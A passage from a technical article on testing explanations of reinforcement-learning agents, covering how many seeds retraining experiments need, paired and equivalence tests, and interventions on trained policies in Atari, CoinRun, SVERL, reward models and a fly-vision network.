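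The second term matters more on real robots, where each test takes a person's time. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) tested imitation policies on a low-cost arm and found that the same trained policy's score varied between tests, so it reports the spread between repeated tests separately from the spread between trained policies. One type of policy did worse with 100 demonstrations than the trend suggested, but two seeds for each amount of data were too few to tell whether this dip was real.

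The trading test covers a single history of 1,258 trading days, with no separate episodes. Yerra and Allam ran one significance test on daily returns, comparing the average of their 21 PPO agents with buying and holding all 30 stocks, and found no significant difference (p = 0.631). Days are a reasonable unit for checking whether these particular agents beat the market by more than day-to-day luck would explain. But this comparison doesn't show whether new agents trained without the news would do worse.

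More seeds can't make up for only one market history, because every agent trades through the same five years. With 840 seeds per group, we would know the average effect of the news scores in 2019–2023 precisely but still not know whether it held in other years. This is a concern because the single agent from the first test beat buying and holding in only one of five sub-periods, from May 2020 to December 2021.

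The choice of training data can add variation too. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) trained models on three separate batches of data with eight seeds per batch. The training seed accounted for at most 10% of the variance in scores. Most of the rest came from the choice of batch and from unexplained differences between runs, so an experiment with only one batch would have missed an important source of uncertainty.

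### When a shared seed helps

Experimenters often train the full and masked agents on the same list of seeds and compare them pair by pair. If the two groups have the same standard deviation and the correlation between paired returns is $\rho$, the variance of the average difference is

$$\frac{2\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{n}.$$

The number of seeds needed therefore shrinks by a factor of $1-\rho$. With a correlation of 0.9, the 840 seeds per group become 84.

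*When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (Sharma, 2025) measured these correlations in a simulated economy where a government learns to set taxes. One group of governments could also pay a universal basic income. Over 22 shared seeds, the correlations between the two groups' results ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. In one comparison, the basic income lowered wealth inequality (measured from 0 to 1) by 0.039. The 95% confidence interval for this change ran from −0.052 to −0.027 with pairing and from −0.097 to 0.018 without it, so only the paired analysis showed a clear effect.

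Sharma suggests that training settles into one of a few tax regimes, and that the seed largely determines which one, whether or not basic income is available. The seed may not have this effect in other tasks. Pairing also helps when the seed sets the difficulty of the task, for example when it produces a maze that is hard for both agents.

The trading agents all face the same prices, so a shared seed can match only their initial weights and random exploration. The initial weights match only if the mask sets the news scores to 3 instead of deleting those inputs. The agents' training experience still diverges once they make different trades.

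Evaluation-time masking gives much more strongly correlated pairs because both measurements use the same trained weights. If we treat the Wilcoxon p-values as paired t-test p-values, they imply a correlation of roughly 0.8 to 0.9 between an agent's Sharpe ratios with and without the scores. At that correlation, about 120 to 150 trained agents would be enough to detect an evaluation-time drop of 0.013. We can't assume the correlation would be as high between separately trained agents without checking.

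When the correlation is negative, pairing makes the comparison less precise. With few seeds, pairing also loses some precision when the correlation is zero, although Sharma says it has no disadvantage in that case. With five pairs, a 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors either side of the estimate, compared with 2.31 for two independent groups of five, so the correlation has to exceed about 0.3 before pairing narrows the interval. The experimenter should choose the analysis before seeing the results, because running both tests and reporting the smaller p-value produces extra false positives.

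### Confidence intervals and failed runs

A confidence interval is more informative than a p-value because it gives the range of drops compatible with the data. If two independently trained groups of 21 agents had produced the averages and standard deviations in the trading study, the 95% interval for the drop would run from −0.046 to 0.072. The news scores could then help five times as much as estimated, or could hurt performance.

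This interval assumes that the averages are roughly normally distributed. The bootstrap avoids this assumption by drawing new samples, with replacement, from the observed returns. It recalculates the difference thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the results. Because it only reuses the observed runs, it works badly when there are few of them.

Colas and colleagues showed that a comparison with five seeds per algorithm can find a difference where none exists. They ran the same code as if it were two algorithms on a simulated running robot, with five seeds each. Welch's t-test gave a p-value of 0.031, and the bootstrap interval for the difference ran from 259 to 1,564, so both tests found a significant difference. In a similar experiment in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson and colleagues split ten runs of one algorithm into two groups of five, and the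 groups differed with a p-value of 0.0016.

To find out how often this happens, Colas and colleagues repeatedly split 42 runs of one algorithm into two random groups. With five seeds per group, the bootstrap gave a false positive about 10% of the time instead of the intended 5%, while the rate for Welch's test was only slightly above 5%. They recommend Welch's test and advise against the bootstrap with fewer than 20 runs. Patterson and colleagues prefer the bootstrap for most comparisons, but they expect more runs and say five are almost never enough for a strong claim.

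An interval can't account for a kind of failure that never appears in the sample. Patterson and colleagues describe a task in which about 5% of agents do extremely badly. An experiment with ten runs has about a 60% chance of including none of these agents, in which case the results look better and more consistent than they should. For this task, about 30 runs were enough to estimate the average well.

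The interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarters of the runs and averages the rest, is popular because extreme runs don't affect it. In a masking experiment, this can hide the main result. Suppose all 20 full agents score 100, while 16 of the 20 masked agents score 100 and four score 0. The mean falls from 100 to 80, but the interquartile mean stays at 100 because all four failures are in the discarded worst quarter. Patterson and colleagues consider the interquartile mean most useful for combining results from many tasks, some trivially easy or nearly impossible.

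Runs do sometimes split into successes and failures. In the hardest setting in *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, about 60% of runs scored near 0.80 and 40% near 0.09, although with only ten seeds the evidence for two separate groups was suggestive, not conclusive (p = 0.07). Hardly any such runs score near their average, so it is better to report the share of successful runs and the average score among the successes, as with the robot that sometimes failed to learn to stand up. However, comparing success rates takes many seeds. By the same normal approximation, detecting a fall from 90% to 70% takes about 59 runs per group.

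### Several features at once

Testing each feature separately gives more chances for a false positive. If none of 20 features has an effect and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level is 64%. The Bonferroni correction, which Colas and colleagues recommend, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. For a difference of one standard deviation, this raises the number of seeds needed per group from 16 to 23 with four features and to 30 with 20 features.

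The tests usually aren't independent, because every masked group is compared with the same full agents. If those agents get lucky seeds, every feature looks more important than it is. Training more full agents than masked agents of any one kind helps. With four masks and 120 training runs, using 40 runs for the full agents and 20 for each mask gives about 10% less variance in each comparison than using 24 for every group.

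Hiding all four news scores together may be a better test than hiding each one separately. On days with news, a single combination of the four scores accounts for 82% of their variation, so agents trained without one could probably learn much of the same information from the other three. Hiding all four prevents this and needs only one comparison.

### Tuning the masked agents

Part of a retraining drop can come from settings, such as the learning rate, that suit only the full agents. Patterson and colleagues show how large this effect can be with a standard algorithm on a simulated lunar lander. The algorithm looked much worse than a supposedly new method when it used settings borrowed from another task, but tuning it for the lander greatly improved its performance.

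Tuning only the masked agents would be unfair in the other direction, so both groups should get the same number of candidate settings and the same number of runs per setting. The final comparison then needs new runs, because the best of several noisy averages is usually too high. Suppose ten settings are equally good and each gets five seeds. The highest average will exceed the true value by about 0.7 of the standard deviation between seeds, on average. If only the masked agents had this advantage, it could hide a substantial drop in their performance.

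Patterson and colleagues describe a two-stage procedure that avoids the problem by choosing the settings with one set of seeds and then training the final agents with new ones. For the trading agent, testing ten settings with five seeds each in both groups, then training final agents with 16 new seeds per group, would take 132 runs, or about four days. The tuning should use part of the 2013–2018 data, because choosing settings by their performance in the 2019–2023 test period would leave no unseen data for the final comparison.

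The two-stage procedure still leaves out some uncertainty, because the first stage may pick a poor setting by chance. The second stage would then measure that setting very precisely but would not correct the choice. Repeating the choice on resampled tuning runs shows how much the result depends on it.

Unequal tuning may also explain some of the difference in Sharpe ratio between soft actor-critic and PPO. Yerra and Allam attribute the difference to the algorithms because both received the same inputs, but they acknowledge that they can't guarantee both had equally good settings.

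### Showing that a feature is unnecessary

A non-significant drop does not show that a feature is unnecessary for training. With 21 seeds per group, an experiment would miss a true drop of 0.013 about 93% of the time, and would often miss one several times larger. Running fewer seeds makes a non-significant result more likely, so treating it as proof would lead smaller experiments to label more features unnecessary.

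An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. Before training, the experimenter chooses a margin $m$, the largest difference that would be too small to matter. The test assumes that the true difference is at least that large and checks whether the data contradict this. If $\hat\Delta$ is the measured drop and $SE$ its standard error, the two groups count as equivalent at the 5% level when

$$\frac{m-\hat\Delta}{SE}>t_{0.95}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{m+\hat\Delta}{SE}>t_{0.95},$$

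where $t_{0.95}$ is the usual critical value for a one-sided test, about 1.68 for two groups of 21. Both conditions hold exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the drop lies between $-m$ and $m$.

For two independent groups with the trading study's numbers, the 90% interval for the difference between them would run from −0.036 to 0.062. If the margin is 0.092, a tenth of the full agents' average Sharpe ratio, the groups are equivalent. If it is 0.05, the result is inconclusive. The experimenter must therefore fix the margin before seeing the interval, because otherwise they could choose one that gives the answer they want.

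To show that a feature is unnecessary, it is enough to rule out a large *drop*. A large gain without the feature, like that of the cloned drivers without their history, also shows that training doesn't need it. Only the first of the two conditions then applies, and the test is known as a non-inferiority test. If the true drop is zero, the number of seeds per group for 80% power is about

$$n=\frac{2(1.645+0.84)^2\sigma^2}{m^2}\approx\frac{12.4\,\sigma^2}{m^2}.$$

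Showing that the drop in the Sharpe ratio is smaller than a margin of 0.05 takes about 45 seeds per group, or just under three days of training, if the true drop is zero. If the true drop is 0.013, only 0.037 of the margin is left, and the number rises to about 82. That is still far fewer than the 840 needed to detect a drop of 0.013, because the experimenter doesn't have to show that the drop differs from zero. With several thousand seeds, a drop of 0.013 would be both statistically significant and well within the margin.

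The margin should depend on how much time and money it takes to keep the feature. Scoring the 40,850 news articles took about 17.5 hours and required a paid language model, so a trader might accept a slightly lower Sharpe ratio to avoid scoring them. A smaller margin would make sense for a free input, such as yesterday's closing price, because the trader has less reason to accept a lower ratio in exchange for dropping it.

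## Atari and CoinRun: intervening on the trained policy itself

Retraining with any number of seeds produces new agents, which may solve the task differently from the agent that the attribution scores describe. To find out how a particular agent works, an experimenter can keep its weights fixed, change part of what it sees or computes, and observe how it behaves.

### Testing saliency maps in Breakout and Amidar

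Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, used this approach to test claims based on saliency maps, which show attribution scores as a heat map over an image. They surveyed papers about game-playing agents and found 46 such claims. In 40 of them, researchers didn't just describe where the agent "focuses" but also inferred what it had learned. Only three claims came with further experimental evidence.

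Most saliency methods blur or cover part of the screen, which produces images the game never would. Atrey and colleagues instead used Toybox, a set of Atari games in which the experimenter can set the position of every object. The game then draws the screen as usual. The researchers trained agents to play Breakout and Amidar and computed three kinds of saliency map, based on gradients, blurring small regions, and masking whole objects.

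In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. A well-known strategy is to dig a tunnel through the bricks so that the ball bounces around behind them. Atrey and colleagues tested whether a trained agent had learned to aim at tunnels, as the tunnel's high saliency suggested. If it had, the tunnel should stay salient wherever it is. But when they shifted the bricks, the tunnel's saliency fell as it moved left and rose as it moved right. Moving the ball and paddle along with the bricks didn't restore the original pattern. The tunnel alone therefore couldn't explain the saliency, which depended on location.

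In Amidar, the player has to cover a network of passages while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure, so perhaps the agent used the score to track its route. To test this, Atrey and colleagues reset the displayed score to zero every few steps, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. The agent's reward changed in all four versions, typically because it died early, and they single out the two versions with jumping scores as harmful. But the saliency of the score changed over time almost as it did in the normal game. The correlations between the change in reward and the change in object saliency ranged from 0.041 to 0.274, and only one of the four was significant.

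The agent's reward depended on the displayed score, so the saliency map correctly highlighted it, but the map did not show which changes to the score would reduce the reward. The lookup explanation also has a problem, because an agent that chose its moves by looking up the score should have done badly with a frozen score too.

The third claim was that the Amidar agent had learned to spot nearby enemies, since these seemed more salient than distant ones. Over 1,000 frames, Atrey and colleagues found almost no relation between distance and saliency for most of the five enemies. Their conclusion that there is no relation is slightly too strong, because one enemy had a correlation of −0.275 in the predicted direction. They also report −0.298 for another enemy, but its p-value of 0.35 fits a correlation of −0.030. When they moved the enemies, the correlations ranged from −0.063 to 0.039, and none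 differed significantly from zero.

These experiments show that researchers had read too much into saliency maps. They show less about the agents, because in Breakout and in the enemy test Atrey and colleagues measured how the saliency changed, not how the agent played. An agent could avoid nearby enemies without those enemies becoming more salient. The natural way to test whether the Breakout agent aims at tunnels is to move the tunnel and measure where the agent sends the ball.

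### The coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, a platform game, the agent starts at the left of each level and earns a reward for reaching a coin, which is normally at the far right. On the way it has to jump over obstacles and avoid enemies. Experimenters trained agents on these levels with PPO, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, picking it up only if they happened to bump into it.

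An earlier attribution analysis of a different CoinRun agent found that seeing the coin seemed to raise the agent's estimate of its future reward. When the experimenters tested that agent with the coin moved, it ignored the coin too. In their own agents, the estimate rose far more when the right-hand wall came into view than when the coin did. The attribution result may have been correct for ordinary levels, where the coin and the wall appear together, but it was a poor guide to what the agent would pursue when the two were separated.

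As a thought experiment, suppose someone retrained agents on the ordinary levels with the coin made invisible. The reward stays at the far right, so running right still earns it. The new agents would probably do as well as the old ones, and the retraining drop would be about zero. This would show that training doesn't need the coin's image. But the drop would be the same whether the original agent had been running to the coin or just running right:

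| Test | Original agent seeks the coin | Original agent runs right |
|---|---|---|
| Return on ordinary levels | high | high |
| Retraining drop with the coin invisible | about zero | about zero |
| Return with the coin moved | high | low |

Only the last test separates the two possibilities, and it has to use the original agent.

If the agents were retrained on levels with the coin in random places, the retraining drop would instead be large, because agents that could see the coin would have an advantage over agents that had to search for it. The experimenters found that agents ignored the coin less often when more of the training levels had it in a random place. But moving the coin changes the task as well as the agent, so retraining this way shows what the new task requires, not how the original agent worked.

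### Why "move right" has no mask

"Move right" is a pattern in what the policy does across many observations. It can't be masked because it isn't part of the observation.

Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, define a behaviour accordingly, as a function that takes a whole policy and returns a number, with higher numbers for policies that show the behaviour more strongly. For the habit of moving right, one such measure is

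$$m(\pi)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{o\in D}\pi(\text{right}\mid o),$$

where $D$ is a fixed collection of observations and $\pi(\text{right}\mid o)$ is the probability of moving right in each. If every screen in $D$ has the coin to the agent's left, a high value of $m$ is evidence that the agent runs right regardless of the coin. Rachum and colleagues suggest ways to adapt existing explanation methods to such measures, though they have not built one.

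Attribution scores can miss a habit that doesn't depend on the input. If a policy moved right with probability 0.95 whatever was on the screen, integrated gradients and SHAP would both give every input a score of zero, because they only explain how the output differs from a baseline, and the baseline output would also be 0.95. The real CoinRun agents did need the screen to time their jumps, so obstacles would get high scores, but much of the tendency to go right could still be in the baseline.

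Masking the whole screen wouldn't stop the extreme policy from moving right either. Retraining without the screen might well produce the same behavior, because moving right is a sensible choice for an agent without visual input.

### SVERL: one policy with some of its inputs unknown

Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning (SVERL), the method that Beechey and colleagues applied to the simulated taxi, replaces a fixed policy with $\pi_C$, the policy's average over the states that match the known features $C$.

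In the extended account, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, separate three things that a feature can influence: the agent's behaviour, the outcome of that behaviour, and predictions of the outcome. For behaviour, SVERL divides up the change in the probability of an action. For outcomes, it divides up the change in expected return. The return from state $s$ with only the features in $C$ known is

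$$\tilde v_s(C)=\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[G_t\mid S_t=s\big],\qquad \mu(a\mid x)=\begin{cases}\pi_C(a\mid s) & \text{if } x=s,\\ \pi(a\mid x) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $G_t$ is the discounted reward from that moment on. Putting $\tilde v_s(C)$ in place of $v(C)$ in the Shapley formula from the first section gives each feature's score.

The outcome version gives both coordinates a score of zero in the grid world where north is always the best move, which corrects the misleading score for the predicted return. In noughts and crosses, prediction scores err in the opposite direction. An optimal player always draws against a perfect opponent, so the predicted return is always the same and all nine squares score zero, even when the opponent has two marks in a row and the player must block. An outcome score can reflect the risk that a player who couldn't see those marks would fail to block.

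SVERL and retraining can give different scores because the averaged policy is not retrained to work without the hidden feature. In an invented example, an agent has to choose one of three doors. If a lamp is red, the left door gives a reward of 10 and the right door gives nothing. If the lamp is green, these rewards are swapped. The middle door always gives 6. The trained agent uses the lamp to get 10 every time. With the lamp hidden, its averaged policy opens the left and right doors half the time each and gets 5 on average. It never opens the middle door because the original policy never did. Agents trained without the lamp would learn to open the middle door and get 6. The lamp's SVERL score is therefore 5, while its retraining drop is 4.

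Now suppose we add a second lamp that always has the same colour as the first, and the trained network reads only the first.

| Test | First lamp | Second lamp |
|---|---|---|
| SVERL outcome score | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Retraining drop, one lamp hidden | 0 | 0 |
| Loss of return when this lamp alone changes colour | 10 | 0 |

If either lamp is hidden, its colour can be inferred from the other, so the averaged policy is still perfect. SVERL then splits the credit equally between the lamps, even though the network ignores the second one. Keeping the policy fixed therefore isn't enough to reveal its mechanism if the method fills in hidden inputs from the visible ones. Changing only one lamp does reveal the mechanism, but it requires an impossible input, as with the copied features in the regression.

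SVERL outcome scores also apply to one state at a time. The agent loses the features only in state $s$, whereas retraining hides them for the whole episode. Hiding cart-pole's velocities for a single time step would seldom make the pole fall, so the scores could be tiny for features that matter a lot over an episode.

### Approximating the average

Exact SVERL scores take a lot of computation. A policy with 64 inputs, like the walking robot's, has about 18 billion billion subsets of inputs, and each requires an average over the states. Outcome scores take even more, because each combination of a state and a subset defines a slightly different policy whose return must be estimated.

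Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, replace these calculations with trained networks, in a method they call FastSVERL:

1. Train a network to predict the original policy's action probabilities while random sets of features are hidden. Many states look identical to it, so to minimise its squared error it has to predict their average, which is $\pi_C$.
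2. For outcome scores, train a second network to estimate the return for any combination of state and hidden features.
3. Train a last network to predict the Shapley values directly, then adjust its output so that the scores add up to the correct total.

They prove that the learned averages and Shapley values would be exact if the networks were flexible enough and training found the best possible solution. In practice, neither condition holds exactly, and errors in the first network carry over into the scores. An extension they describe as preliminary appears to halve the computation.

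The first step resembles how de Haan and colleagues trained a shared network on random masks. De Haan and colleagues searched for the best mask, whereas Beechey and Şimşek use all the masks to describe the original policy. FastSVERL can also update its scores as an agent trains, without starting again for each new version of the policy.

### Changing activations inside the network

Moving a coin or hiding a feature shows how a policy's actions depend on its inputs, but not how the network computes those actions. To study the computation, researchers change the network's activations, the numbers its components pass to one another. In activation patching, they run the network on two inputs, copy one component's activations from the second run into the first, and measure how much the output changes.

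Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, compared patching with attribution in two reward models, networks that score a language model's answers and provide the reward for its training. Each model has 32 layers, and each layer has two components, an attention block and a small feed-forward network called an MLP. Their outputs add up, so the final score $r$ splits into one term per component:

$$r=w^\top h_0+\sum_{\ell=0}^{31}\big(w^\top a_\ell+w^\top m_\ell\big)+b .$$

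Here $h_0$ represents the input text, $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$ are the outputs of the attention block and the MLP in layer $\ell$, and $w$ and $b$ are the weights and constant that produce the score. A component's attribution is its term in this sum.

Attribution did not predict the effect of patching. If it had, the two rankings of the 64 components would have had a correlation close to 1, but the average correlation was −0.256 in the first model and −0.027 in the second. On a helpfulness example, the last MLP in the first model had the largest attribution, 5.60, but patching it had almost no effect, while patching the first MLP changed the score by 30.31.

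Each average comes from only three pairs of answers, so the exact values mean little. But the highest of the six correlations was 0.125, and an attribution method that reliably identified causes would be unlikely to score that low in all six.

Nadaf's explanation is that parallel paths compensate when one late component is removed. That can't be the whole explanation for the last MLP, because no later component could react to the change. Perhaps the last MLP adds about the same amount to the good answer and the bad one, in which case swapping its activations would make no difference.

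Compensation is nevertheless a real difficulty for this kind of experiment. A two-path network with output

$$y=u+\max(0,\,1-u)$$

illustrates it. Normally $u=1$, so the first path supplies the entire output and the second supplies nothing. If an experimenter sets $u$ to zero, the second path supplies 1 instead and the output doesn't change. Removing only the second path has no effect either, but removing both reduces the output to zero. Testing one component at a time would suggest that neither matters. Redundant inputs cause the same problem in retraining, except that here the backup is already in the trained network.

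### What replaces the missing activation

The result of an activation experiment also depends on the replacement value. Dhawan (2026) tested this in *FlyHack* on a network whose connections follow the wiring of a fruit fly's visual system. Its developers had used supervised learning to train it to estimate motion in videos, so it is not a reinforcement-learning agent. The network has 604 types of connection, few enough to remove each in turn and measure the effect.

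Dhawan compared these measured effects with scores from edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of removing each connection without actually removing it. The experiment had replaced each connection's signal with its average over other videos. Scores based on that same replacement had a rank correlation of 0.872 with the measured effects, but the correlation was only 0.126 for scores based on replacing the signal with zero.

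Both versions were still good at identifying the most important connections. A random connection from the true top 20 ranked above a random one from outside it about 97% of the time with the matching replacement and 93% with the wrong one. The choice of replacement mattered much more for ranking all the connections than for finding the top 20.

A poor replacement can also leak information. In one experiment, Dhawan replaced each connection's signal with its average over the same video the network was processing. A search then seemed to find small circuits, with a median of 4.5 connections, that reproduced the network's behaviour in 16 of 20 cases. Only three of these circuits had any path from the light receptors to the output, so the others couldn't have been processing the video. The averages had carried information about the video's motion into the network, much as the shape of a mask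 can reveal the label to an image classifier.

### Do equally good agents work the same way?

Dhawan's results suggest that separate training runs often produce different mechanisms, which would make the difference between the original agent and its retrained replacements matter more. The fly network's developers released 50 separately trained copies with the same wiring, and Dhawan ran the same tests on each.

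One test silenced the cells that flies use to detect motion. Afterward, 40 of the 50 copies of the network reproduced their normal response on at most two of eight test videos, while two copies still did so on at least six. Another test searched for a small set of cell types that could preserve the network's sensitivity to direction. It found such a set in 25 of the 50 copies, and one cell type appeared in all 25 sets.

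Dhawan found no sign that these differences were related to how well the copies performed their task (p = 0.78 for the search and 0.31 for the silencing). This doesn't prove that the copies performed equally well, especially since the origins of the released error scores are poorly documented. The silencing test also removed some inputs to the network's final stage, so it can't show whether a copy needed those cells for its internal processing. But Dhawan cites a similar conclusion from Karaneen and colleagues, who retrained such networks and found that those with similar task performance did not reliably have the same circuit.

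Avery and colleagues trained reinforcement learning agents on three Atari games, then changed the state of the game and compared the agents' actions. Training procedures that produced high-scoring agents did not necessarily produce agents that responded alike to these changes.

Agents can still share a broad pattern. The CoinRun experimenters' agents and the previously published agent all ran right. In the walking robot's policies, the same four sensor types had the highest attribution scores across ten seeds per gait. Agents that agree at this level may still have different internal circuits, since two networks can use input from the same sensor but process it differently.

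It is safer to repeat an intervention on several trained agents before attributing the result to the training procedure. If half of all agents have some property, as with Dhawan's search, testing one agent predicts whether another has it no better than chance.

### Unfamiliar inputs and unfamiliar agents

As with the damaged photographs, the best argument for retraining is that the agent never has to act on inputs unlike those it was trained on. When a frozen agent fails after an intervention, the unfamiliar input may be the only cause. The Amidar agent with a random score on its screen might have died because it relied on the score to play, or because the jumping digits disrupted a network that had only ever seen scores rise. Training agents from the start without a score would show whether they need it to play well.

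The same objection applies inside the network, where a patched activation may be unlike anything that normally occurs. Nadaf's software measures how far each patched activation lies from the usual range and flags the distant ones. This makes some misleading results easier to spot, but it doesn't show what the network would have done with a more natural replacement.

The argument for intervening on the original agent is that people want to know about that particular agent. An engineer about to deploy a CoinRun agent wants to know whether it will go for the coin, and training twenty new agents without coins can't show this. Unfamiliar inputs are also sometimes necessary. Seeking the coin and running right lead to the same place in every training level, so the engineer can distinguish them only by testing the agent in a level unlike those. Retraining keeps agents on familiar inputs, which rules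 out this test.

Confusion is also a poor explanation for what the CoinRun agents did. They kept jumping over obstacles and dodging enemies in the altered levels, and they reached the far wall. A confused agent would more likely have got stuck or died.
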